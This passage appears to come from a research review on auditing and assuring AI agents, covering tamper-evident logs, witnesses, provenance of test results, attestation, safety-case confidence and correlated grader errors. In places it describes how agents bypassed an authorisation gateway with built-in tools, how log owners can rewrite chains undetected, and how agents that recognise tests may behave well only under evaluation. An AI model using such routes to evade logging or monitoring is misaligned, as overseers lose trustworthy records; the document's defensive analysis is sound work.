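A hash chain protects only the entries written to it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls and logs each decision in a hash chain. In tests with two agent programs that still had their own built-in tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. The gateway's chain would still have passed verification, even though it had no entry for the action.

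Entries can also disappear by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which two programs writing to one log at the same time silently lost 9.66% of the records, and eight programs lost 31.32%. A crash can also erase entries. In an example from Shaw's *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a $450 refund goes out just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. The surviving chain is shorter but still valid, so an auditor finds no trace of the refund and no sign that anything is missing.

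Shaw studied Oathpost, a service that decides whether agents' tool calls may run. It saves each decision to disk before answering, and refuses to answer if it can't save. Across 70 runs with crashes, network failures and other injected faults, Shaw compared about 156,000 requests with the log and found that no returned decision was missing. For comparison, Shaw changed the settings so that the database confirmed each entry before saving it. In five runs with a crash, the service lost seven decisions it had already sent, yet every chain still passed verification.

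Saving first means that an entry no longer proves the action took place. In the 70 runs, the log contained 287 requests for which the client never received an answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the client had stopped waiting. The protection also depends on configuration, because by default Oathpost's client software lets an action go ahead when the service doesn't answer, and records that it ran without a decision. A shop that wanted to prevent refunds without a record would have to change this setting.

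Other designs try to make omissions visible. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes observers outside the agent that separately number the events on each channel, such as tool calls or messages to other agents. A gap in the numbers then reveals a missing event, but only on monitored channels.

Zhao recommends comparing the log with a record that the agent doesn't write. For external email, this could be the log of a mail gateway that every message must pass through, and for refunds, it could be the payment provider's statement. The auditor should check each record against the other. A payment without a log entry points to a missing record, while an entry without a payment may be false or describe a failed attempt. One confirmed violation contradicts the claim that staff approved every late refund, but to support the claim, the auditor has to account for every late refund. If the relevant part of a log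 is lost, Zhao would call the claim undecidable instead of assuming that the missing entries were fine.

The chain's owner can also defeat it deliberately. Anyone who controls the whole file can delete an embarrassing day's entries, renumber the rest and recalculate every fingerprint, leaving a consistent log. An owner could also keep two versions and show one to a customer and the other to a regulator. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither the plain chain nor the batches detected a second version.

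### An outside witness

An outside witness can expose such a rewrite without seeing what is in the log. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes how this works with an open-source Python package that keeps a hash-chained log of an agent's actions. The witness periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint.

After the coat refund, the witness would store the number of entries, 3, and the latest fingerprint, 92d4. If the owner later changes the approval and recalculates the chain, the third fingerprint becomes 7ab3, which doesn't match. If the owner deletes the last entry, the log has only two entries instead of three. The log can keep growing, but its first three entries must still produce 92d4.

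A witness has to be independent of anyone who might want to change the log, so one run by the vendor would prove nothing to a customer. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, has a commercial interest in this argument because he plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service, but the technical point holds whoever provides the service.

The owner can still rewrite anything added since the witness last stored the values. If the witness stores them once a day, the owner has up to a day to change an entry. Agent Flight Recorder shortens this period by publishing a fingerprint after each batch of events on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. With 100 events in a batch and one event a second, the period is 100 seconds. In the tests, this exposed every attempt to present a second version of the log. But an operator could delay publication, so someone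 has to check that the fingerprints keep arriving.

A witness can't verify an event that was never logged or restore a log that someone has deleted. According to Kuan, investigators of the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the attacking agent's logs. A stored fingerprint would have helped them check those logs, but it couldn't have recovered the rest.

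### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

A customer may ask the shop to delete their messages, but the chain depends on nobody deleting anything from it. The shop therefore encrypts each message and stores it outside the chain, and the log entry contains only the message's fingerprint. If the shop deletes the message, the entry stays the same and the chain still verifies.

aiAuthZ works this way. When it erases old data it clears the encrypted contents, keeps the entries and adds a new entry recording the erasure. Agent Flight Recorder can instead make data unreadable by destroying the encryption keys. The software derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so deleting only the event's key isn't enough, because anyone who has the batch key could recreate it. Separate keys are useful in an audit, though, because the operator can let an auditor read three events out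 of a thousand without revealing the rest.

A fingerprint can also reveal personal data if the original is easy to guess. Someone who suspects that an entry refers to a certain email address could hash that address and compare the result. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, so that nobody can test a guess without the secret key. Halo-record hashes the raw values and keeps a redacted summary. It finds data to redact by looking for common patterns, so it would probably remove a card number but miss a customer's description of an illness.

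Erasing data also removes evidence. After the shop deletes the coat customer's message, an auditor can still confirm that the agent paid $80 without approval but can no longer judge whether the customer's story was a good reason. Wang and colleagues note that collecting less data conflicts with proving that a log is intact. It is also uncertain whether these methods satisfy privacy law. Bindschaedler and colleagues say this depends on the jurisdiction, how long the data is kept and whether the remaining details still identify someone.

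### What recording costs

Calculating fingerprints takes very little time compared with running a model. aiAuthZ added at most 30 microseconds to a decision, while the model calls took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds. Agent Flight Recorder typically needed about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record an event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds. The entries Shah and Kathrotia proposed took 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds and averaged 524 bytes. At that size, if the refund agent handles 10,000 conversations a month with 20 recorded events each, its entries would take up about 105 megabytes a month.

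The stored contents need more space, especially for agents that work from screenshots. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that the images from a run with a thousand recorded events could take up hundreds of megabytes or more. Some checks, such as whether a summary has kept every constraint, also require an extra language model call each time.

Waiting for the disk is much slower than hashing. Saving the entry took about 45% of Oathpost's server time per decision when the service wasn't busy. A single customer organisation could typically get 58.5 decisions a second before too many answers took longer than half a second. Shaw measured this on one laptop, so other machines will differ, but another prototype that Shaw cites had the same bottleneck. That prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second when it saved entries in groups and 242 when it saved them one at a time. The slower method would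 be fast enough for the shop, which receives about one refund request every four minutes.

The cost of publishing fingerprints depends heavily on the blockchain. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues projected $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and about $6,900 on Ethereum itself.

Structured log entries can save time when investigating an incident. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check that had assessed a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 results, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only that one. They wrote the queries themselves and knew what they had planted, so investigators of a real incident should expect a smaller advantage.

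### Who holds the log and who can check it

The five systems use similar cryptography but differ in whom a reviewer has to trust.

| System | Who holds the log | What someone else holds | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Kathrotia's recorder | The agent's operator, in a store the agent can't change | Nothing | The operator, whom the design assumes to be honest |
| aiAuthZ | The gateway's operator, on a separate machine from the agent | Nothing, unless the operator stores the latest fingerprint elsewhere | The operator; outsiders have to trust it |
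| Oathpost | The decision service, with a separate chain for each customer organisation | Any copies that the customer has exported | Anyone with an exported copy |
| Halo-record | The company that supplies the agent | The entry count and latest fingerprint, if there is a witness | Anyone with the file, although only a witness can reveal a full rewrite |
| Agent Flight Recorder | The operator | Batch fingerprints on a public blockchain | Anyone who receives the entry and its proof |

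Moving the log to another machine protects it from the agent but not from the company that runs both. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about any log that stays under the operator's control. aiAuthZ has a further weakness. It verifies each user's message with a secret key that the gateway also holds, so an outsider in a dispute couldn't rule out that the gateway forged the message. Kodathala accepts this in exchange for speed and suggests signing with private keys where outsiders need proof.

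A blockchain is useful mainly when two organisations are in dispute and haven't already agreed on someone to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient for internal audits if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. They suggest that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already chosen an auditor.

If the shop runs its own refund agent, it mainly needs to guard against tampering by the agent and its own staff. Storage that can't be overwritten and regular comparison with the payment provider's statement would cover most of the risk. If the shop buys the agent from a vendor that also keeps the log, it should ask for an independent witness. It could also act as the witness itself by saving the log's entry count and latest fingerprint every day.

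## How does provenance show that a test result applies to the agent in use?

Suppose the shop tested release 14 of the refund agent in December and found no unauthorised refunds in 3,000 trials, enough to support a rate below 0.1%. By February, the supplier has updated the model, an engineer has shortened the agent's instructions, and the agent has a new tool for tracking deliveries. The December result is still true of the agent that the shop tested, but whether it applies to the February agent depends on whether the result relied on anything that has since changed.

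Engineers can identify an ordinary program by its hash, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that customers of a hosted AI model have only a name. That name refers to whatever combination of weights, system prompts, filters, settings and servers the provider is running at that moment. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

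Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "bound" if the identifier leads to one and the same configuration wherever people will rely on the claim:

$$r(i;c)=s \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

Here $i$ is the identifier, $s$ is the tested configuration, and $C$ is the set of times, places and users that the claim covers. For the shop, $C$ is every refund conversation from January to March. An unbound claim may be true of the tested system, but nobody can work out later which system that was.

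OpenAI returns a code with each response, called the system fingerprint, to help customers notice changes. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this code across six model names over two months. None of the names was stable enough by their definition, including the dated ones, which are supposed to refer to a fixed version. A customer who sees a new code can't rule out that the model behaves differently, though the code doesn't prove that it does.

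Customers can also regularly send a model the same questions and look for shifts in its answers. This behavioural fingerprinting doesn't require the provider's help, but a provider that knew the questions could tune a new configuration to answer them like the old one.

### The history of one test result

The shop needs the December result's provenance to find out what the result relied on. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), the main document of the PROV standard, describes an item's history using three types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a dataset or a report. An activity takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It may be a person, an organisation or running software, so the term is much broader than in "AI agent".

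The shop's result could have the following history.

| Activity | Entities it used | Entities it generated | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | November's refund requests | Scenario set 5 | Test engineer |
| Trials | Scenario set 5, release 14 | 3,000 traces and payment records | Test engineer |
| Grading | Traces, payment records, returns policy, grading script 2 | 3,000 verdicts | Grading software, on behalf of the test engineer |
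| Calculation | Verdicts | "No unauthorised refunds; upper bound 0.1%" | Analyst |
| Reporting | The calculated figure | Test report | Head of risk |

In PROV, each link has a named relation. For example, the trials "used" release 14. A reviewer can follow the links back from the 0.1% to the release that produced it. If someone finds a bug in the grading script, the reviewer can also follow the links forward to every figure that depended on the script.

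An entity's "fixed aspects" determine whether the tested agent and the live one count as the same entity. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be two entities. Release 14 with December's model and release 14 with February's model should also be two entities. If the shop identifies the release only by its number, the record will show a match even if the model has changed. The shop should instead fix the model version, instructions, tools, harness, settings and stored memory.

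W3C also warns that an item isn't necessarily derived from everything its maker used. For example, a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas. Suppose the testers started with 3,500 scenarios and left out 500 because the conversations crashed. The trials would have used all 3,500, but the figure would be derived from only 3,000. The reviewer would want to know this, because the longest and most difficult conversations may have crashed most often.

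The provenance record has its own history. PROV lets people group statements into a "bundle" and record who made them and when. A reviewer might trust the table less if the test engineer typed it from memory in February than if the testing software wrote it during the trials.

### Extending the record to an agent's steps

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C's provenance model to the steps inside an agent's run. It treats each tool execution and each call to a language model as an activity. The graph records the prompt and model each call used and the response it generated, and links that response to the tool execution that relied on it. The same graph includes ordinary steps, such as running a simulation.

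One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors measure each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the effects of different settings, and other software scores the options. An agent then uses GPT-4o to choose one. Each choice becomes an input to the next, so a mistake on layer 2 could affect the rest of a print with thousands of layers.

Souza and colleagues show five queries that an engineer could run on the graph. The engineer could use them to trace a decision back to the first sensor reading, list the options and reasoning for one layer, retrieve the prompt behind a surprising choice, follow a choice's influence on later layers, and find where faulty data came from and how far it spread. The evaluation was preliminary. The researchers used a workflow that imitated the printing process because the live connection between the sensors and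 the simulation was unfinished, and they didn't measure how often the queries find the real cause of an error.

If the shop kept such graphs for both its trials and its live conversations, it could pick a February refund and compare the model, prompt and tools with those in the December trials. The first version of PROV-AGENT would support only part of that comparison, because it records the model's name, provider and settings but only an ID and a name for the agent. The design can also hold tool versions and other configuration details, but the shop would need to add them.

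### Bills of materials for AI systems

A bill of materials lists what a system contains. Companies use software bills of materials to check, for instance, whether a program includes a library with a known security flaw. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of the minimum elements that a bill of materials for an AI system should include. This list supplements the elements recommended for all software, which a group of national agencies updated in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

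The AI list has 50 elements in seven groups, covering the bill itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The most useful elements for matching a test to an agent are the system's version and components, the hash of the model file and the hash of each dataset, including any evaluation datasets. A reviewer could compare the bill for the tested system with the bill for the live one and ask about every difference.

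This comparison would have a large gap for the refund agent. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells authors to enter "unknown" for the model's hash if they don't have the file, and a shop that uses a hosted model doesn't have it. None of the 50 elements is specifically for the agent's instructions either. The group considered an element for the system's autonomy but left it out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently. The list is voluntary, so the shop could add entries for instructions, permissions and memory to its bills.

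Whoever writes a bill should also sign it. A reader can then check that the named author signed the bill and that nobody has changed it since. The signature would still be valid if the author forgot to list the delivery tool.

### What a signed test result proves

An attestation has the same limitation. If the test engineer signs a statement that release 14 completed 3,000 trials without an unauthorised refund, the signature identifies who made the statement, but it would be equally valid if every simulated customer had given up after one refusal or if the engineer had invented the trials.

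*Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google and found that none of them offers the basic protection of cryptographically signing its results. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), developers' self-reported evaluations provide very little confidence on their own.

Special hardware can remove the need to take the engineer's word for what ran. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer designed to keep even the machine's operator from reading or altering what happens inside. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the software in it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used such an environment to connect a test result to a model in service:

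1. The model's provider and an auditor each send encrypted files to the sealed area, so neither has to show the other the model or the test questions.
2. Software in the sealed area hashes the model, the test code and the dataset, and runs the test. It then publishes a signed statement that ties the three hashes to the result.
3. When the provider later serves the model from a sealed area, the software hashes it again and stops if the hash doesn't match the published one. Users receive a signed statement with each answer, linking it to the tested model.

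The shop needs the third step, but an agent includes more than its model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a broader check for a government agency that uses AI to assess grant applications. The agency publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software. An independent verifier then compares the running system with the list. The shop could publish a similar list for release 14 that also covers the agent's tools and permissions.

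Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. In the sealed area, the model processed 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. If each of the shop's 3,000 trials required 1,000 tokens, they would take about 19 days on one machine with a sealed area, instead of about four hours on the ordinary processor. The researchers expect the extra cost to fall to around fivefold with graphics processors that support sealed computing. Users would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

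The researchers had to compress the model to fit in the sealed area's limited memory, which added another difference between the tested system and the one in use. Their method can prove that a compressed model was made from a particular original, and they suggest that a provider could test the compressed model and deploy the original. But this proof doesn't show that the two models behave the same way. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9% in a setup that also differed in other ways.

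*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes another prototype, which ties individual outcomes to the state of the machine. In a trial with four cases, the checking software classified an old signed statement as expired when it was presented again, and it rejected a forged outcome. The trial used a stand-in for the model's hash instead of measuring a real model. An outsider also couldn't confirm an outcome by running the model again, because the same input may produce a different output. Matching hashes therefore show that two systems have the same measured parts, but not that they will respond identically.

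### Which changes void which evidence?

The shop can use the provenance links to decide which tests to repeat after a change. Requiring every hash to match would be too strict, because correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting would void every test result.

| Change | Tests of the harness's refund cap | Trial conversations | List of tools that give customers money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Keep | Rerun | Keep |
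| An engineer edits the instructions | Keep | Rerun | Keep |
| An engineer edits the refund code in the harness | Rerun | Rerun | Check |
| The agent gets a voucher tool | Keep | Rerun | Redo |
| Someone finds a bug in the grading script | Keep | Grade the saved traces again | Keep |
| The shop lowers its limit from 0.1% to 0.05% | Keep | Keep, but add about 3,000 clean trials | Keep |

A model update doesn't affect the tests of the refund cap because testers sent their requests straight to the harness. Another advantage of relying on the harness for a claim is that the evidence lasts longer.

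If the shop reran only 300 of the scenarios after a small edit and saw no failures, the new trials alone would support a bound of 1%, not the original 0.1%. To keep the original bound, the shop would have to argue that the edit couldn't have made the agent more generous, and a reviewer could challenge that argument.

Evidence can also expire when nobody has changed the agent, for instance because customers have learned new ways to trick it. PROV has a relation called invalidation that marks the end of an entity's useful life. W3C illustrates it with a two-for-one beer offer that ends with happy hour, after which the bar will no longer accept the voucher, though it may still exist. Likewise, a test report can expire while its hash and signature remain valid.

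### An "inconclusive" result at a software delivery gate

Software companies run automatic checks before they accept a change to their code, and some now use AI agents as checkers. Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates*, built software that decides whether the evidence for such a checker is still current. They calculate its status as

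$$\text{status}=\text{ASSURE}(T,\pi,B(E,\kappa)).$$

$T$ is a tree of claims and tests, and $\pi$ is the company's policy, including its thresholds. $E$ is the stored evidence, and $\kappa$ is a fingerprint of the checker's current configuration. The filter $B$ admits only evidence that matches this configuration, is recent enough and is intact. If the company tightens a threshold, the software applies the new policy to the same evidence. Changing the model changes $\kappa$, so the filter rejects the old evidence.

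The status can be pass, pass with exceptions, fail or inconclusive. It is inconclusive when required evidence is missing or doesn't match, so the software can't carry over last month's pass to a new model. The policy then determines whether to hold the code change or let it through with a recorded exception. If the status is inconclusive, the refund shop could have staff approve every refund until it has run new trials. Lupo and colleagues also let a company mark parts of the tree as mandatory, so the whole claim fails if any of those parts fails. The Copilot example from the same lead author had no such rule.

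The software was tried on RepoAudit, an agent that looks for bugs in code. RepoAudit ran 40 times with GPT-4o mini and 40 times with GPT-4.1, always on one small test of a single type of Python bug. When the model changed, the software withdrew the old evidence and reported "inconclusive". Applying a stricter policy to unchanged evidence changed the status from "pass with exceptions" to "fail".

Recalculating the status took at most 1.1 milliseconds across three policy changes. Updating 1,000 cases took at most 1.62 seconds, below the 5-second limit the researchers had set beforehand. The 1,000 cases were copies of one set of evidence with different fingerprints, and everything ran on one computer. The times exclude running RepoAudit. After a model update, the shop would find out almost immediately that its evidence was out of date, but replacing it would still require thousands of trials.

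The experiment didn't measure how well RepoAudit finds bugs or how often the software would delay good code. The filter can also miss changes. If a provider changed a model without changing anything it reports to customers, $\kappa$ would stay the same and the filter would still accept the old evidence.

### An auditor for agents that nobody is watching

Many companies have no such system, and some of their agents have no engineer. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent built by staff in the legal department of a large aerospace company. When someone asked how the company would notice if the agent stopped working properly, and who would receive the alert, nobody knew.

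Levy and Berger propose giving each agent a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions that software checks on a schedule and after relevant changes. For an agent that extracts information from technical documents, the contract might require that the documents are available, searches return current material, the tools work, the output has the right fields, and someone is responsible for the agent. Meeting these conditions doesn't establish that the agent's answers are correct.

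A prototype auditor, built as a custom version of ChatGPT, assessed six scenarios. In four, the evidence showed a clear fault, such as a missing document or an agent without an owner, and the auditor correctly declared the agent "not ready". In the fifth, nobody could confirm that the sources were up to date, and it answered "unknown". In the sixth, it reported that an outsider couldn't verify the agent's private settings. The last two answers are encouraging because a language model could easily have written that everything was fine.

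All six answers matched the expected ones, but the researchers had written both the scenarios and the expected answers. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real problems, six correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to 39%. Levy and Berger didn't estimate how many faults the auditor would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. The auditor also depends on a hosted model, so an update could change its behaviour too, and nothing automatically checks the auditor.

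### Combining results for separate components

An update often affects only one part of a system, and retesting everything is expensive. Xiaofei Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes attaching a machine-readable statement to each component. The statement names a property, describes it, and gives the metric, the value, the conditions of the test and a link to the evidence, including the component's hash. Three kinds of rule then determine what happens to these statements:

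- Propagation rules carry a property through a change. In the worked example, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95, and someone adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80. The rule takes the weighted average, which is 0.92.
- Aggregation rules combine components. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, one suggested rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6.
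- Dependency rules make one statement rely on another. For instance, the score of a search model counts only if the logs show that its training finished properly.

When a component changes, the software follows the links forward and rechecks only what depends on that component. The software can also act on live results. In the example, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5%. A rate above 3% breaks the policy and alerts an engineer, and a rate above 4% makes the software restore the previous version.

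The example uses invented numbers to illustrate the method and doesn't test whether the rules predict a real system's behavior. Both calculations could easily mislead. The average of 0.92 describes the documents, but if most customers ask about the topics in the new ones, the accuracy of the material they rely on will be closer to 0.80. The rule for voting models is also less cautious than it looks, because if the two models fail on different inputs and the pair needs both to be right, it could succeed only 40% of the time. An automatic rule is an inference in the safety argument, so the developer has to justify it and test some of its predictions on the whole system.

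### Can a case stay current while its argument is wrong?

The voucher example shows the danger of keeping a case up to date automatically. Software could confirm every night that the list of the agent's tools was accurate, and the case would pass even though everyone had overlooked the vouchers, because no hash or timestamp would reveal the omission. A dashboard that refreshes every few seconds could discourage people from asking what is missing, because it makes the case look carefully maintained. This would be a faster version of the "paper safety" that the Nimrod inquiry criticised. Lupo and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their software, which can reject outdated evidence but can't correct a wrong benchmark label or an unsupported finding.

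Because automation has limits, Xiaofei Zhao adds a human review that software can't replace. An expert examines a question that is hard to measure and signs a written judgement, and the policy blocks deployment without that judgement. The shop could apply this to the argument itself by having a reviewer sign the statement that the agent has only three ways to overpay a customer. The signature would lapse whenever someone changed the list of tools, so adding the voucher tool would require the reviewer to check the argument again.

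This answers the objection well if the reviewer thinks about the question, but a signature can't prove that they did. If every small edit required a new signature, the reviewer would probably start approving edits without reading them. The shop should therefore save these reviews for changes that could break the argument, such as new tools or permissions, and leave routine checks to software. It could also occasionally give the reviewer an argument with a deliberate mistake and see whether they refuse to sign.

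## How much confidence can the combined evidence justify?

Suppose the shop has updated all its evidence for the refund agent. It has tests of the harness, 3,000 clean trial conversations, a checked list of tools and an audit of some real refunds. Each leaves some doubt. For instance, the simulated customers may have been less persistent than real ones, and whoever checked the tools may have missed something. The head of risk has to decide whether the combined evidence is strong enough to let the agent pay refunds without staff approval.

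Assurance 2.0 is a method for judging how much confidence the combined evidence justifies. Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher at City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby set it out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and have developed it since. Assessors first check that the argument is valid and that the evidence is strong enough for the claims it directly supports. They then search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), list the doubts they couldn't remove, and ask someone to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They can also estimate their confidence as a probability, but only after judging the argument sound.

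### A seven-day limit on new kinds of cyberattack

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a research team tried the method on the template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so the argument partly relies on reacting quickly. The team worked through a hypothetical claim that the developer would detect any new kind of attack and take its AI offline within seven days. The claim has three parts:

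- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- The developer revises its safety case within five days.
- The developer takes the AI offline within one day of finding that the top claim is false.

The parts add up to seven days only if each one starts as soon as the previous one ends. Barrett and colleagues therefore added this condition to the argument as a "side claim". This makes the argument valid and lets a reviewer see exactly where a delay would break it.

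Assessors weigh the evidence by how much it raises the probability of the claim. A high probability afterwards doesn't show that the evidence is strong, because they may have believed the claim before they saw any evidence.

Defeaters come in three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a payment record showing a refund above the limit. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence itself, such as testers having left out conversations that crashed. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the uncertainty about how persistent the simulated customers were.

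Barrett and colleagues found serious doubts about the seven-day claim. Attackers have sometimes exploited security flaws for long periods before anyone noticed. The developer might also pass a shutdown drill but hesitate to switch off a profitable product in a real emergency. Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved doubt, called a defeater, leaves the affected claim and every claim above it unsupported, however good the rest of the evidence is. Assessors have to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining doubt is minor enough to accept.

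Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism to guard against wishful thinking: by the team itself, by coworkers who didn't work on the case, and by outsiders. In one example they cite, outside reviewers discovered that a missile defence system was at risk of an accidental launch.

Deciding whether to accept the remaining doubts can be harder than finding them. For example, if monitoring might miss a new kind of attack, someone has to estimate the damage from an attack nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues found no method for this in Assurance 2.0, and suggest arguing instead that the affected systems could recover from an unexpected attack.

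### Adding up the doubts

Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to calculate confidence in a claim that depends on several elements. If element $i$ is true with probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{sum of doubts: } P \ge 1-\sum_i(1-p_i), \qquad \text{product: } P=\prod_i p_i.$$

The seven-day claim has seven elements: three judgements about evidence, a side claim for each, and the side claim about timing. Barrett and colleagues gave each element an invented probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying these probabilities gives 17% confidence in the claim. The other method adds up the doubts, where each doubt is one minus the element's probability. They total more than 100%, so this method guarantees no minimum level of confidence.

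For 95% confidence in the whole claim, we would need about 99.3% confidence in each element by either method. In a case with 100 elements, we would need about 99.95% for each. Barrett and colleagues thought such figures would be very hard to justify for questions like whether executives would shut down their product. Even 95% might be too low for a system that could do great harm.

The product is correct only if the elements are independent. The sum of doubts gives a valid lower bound on confidence whether or not they are, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods. In their example, the same staff and budget might support monitoring, revision and shutdown. If one of these works, the others probably do too, so the product would be too low.

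Both methods also produce lower confidence when an argument is written more carefully. Adding the side claim about timing lowers the calculated confidence, although the doubt existed before anyone wrote it down. Assessors may correct for this by adjusting the result by hand, but the result then depends even more on their judgement.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that calculated confidence in a complete version of the cyber case could easily be very low, or even zero. Because the inputs were invented and the methods are conservative, such a result isn't evidence that the AI is dangerous. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, they consider the numbers useful only for comparisons. In the example, refuting the doubt about monitoring would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the one about shutdown would raise it to only 20%. A team with limited time might therefore investigate the doubt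 about monitoring first. Barrett and colleagues still recommend Assurance 2.0, because searching for doubts improves a case even if nobody trusts the final number.

### When two checks share a blind spot

Shared causes have the opposite effect when several checks are meant to catch the same fault. Suppose the shop has two automatic checks for unauthorised refunds, and each misses 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both miss the same refund $0.10\times0.10=1\%$ of the time, so 10 out of 1,000 unauthorised refunds would get past both.

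Now suppose both checks use the same language model as a grader, and it always accepts a certain style of forged supervisor's note as genuine. These notes appear in 5% of unauthorised refunds. Assume that each check still misses 10% of unauthorised refunds overall, and that the two checks' errors are independent when no such note is present.

1. Both checks miss all 50 refunds with a forged note.
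2. Each check misses 100 refunds in total, so it misses another 50 of the remaining 950, or 1 in 19.
3. Both miss the same one of these $950\times\frac{1}{19}\times\frac{1}{19}\approx 2.6$ times.
4. About 53 refunds get past both checks, a joint miss rate of 5.3%.

The shared blind spot makes the joint miss rate more than five times as high, even though neither check is worse on its own. If the 10% miss rate applied only to refunds outside the blind spot, the joint rate would be about 6%.

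A third check with the same grader would hardly help, because about 50 refunds would still get through. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes layered safeguards for generative AI, proves that extra layers can't push the guaranteed miss rate below the share of cases in which all of them fail for a common reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the appeal of layers with ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, which would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If all ten shared the shop's blind spot, they would fail together in one case in twenty.

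Dependence also reduces how much a second test can add to confidence in a claim $C$. If the first test produced result $E_1$ and the second produced $E_2$, then

$$\frac{P(C\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(C\mid E_1)}=\frac{P(E_2\mid C,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid E_1)}.$$

If both tests use the same scenarios and grader, an agent that passes the first will almost certainly pass the second, whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio for the second pass is then close to 1, so that pass adds almost no evidence for the claim.

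A grader model is only one of the things that AI evaluations can share:

- Test design: in Google DeepMind's case that a model couldn't scheme, nine of eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) counts the eleven as about three distinct tests.
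- Labels: a monitor trained on the verdicts of another test will tend to repeat its mistakes.
- Interpretation: two programs that check the same misread rule will agree on the wrong answer.
- The agent: one that recognises tests may behave well in all of them.

### How many opinions are nine AI judges worth?

Using models from different companies helps less than it might seem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example by whether one followed from the other. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, their effective number is

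$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The average correlation between the judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges would never raise that number above 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

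People disagreed about many of these pairs, which may have exaggerated the shared errors. Kohli divided the pairs by how much people disagreed and found that disagreement explained only about 7% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. The same result appears on questions with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

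Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more strongly correlated errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recalls an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people wrote independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. People with similar training tend to make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

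The shop would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as looking for a matching approval in the staff system, than from a third AI grader.

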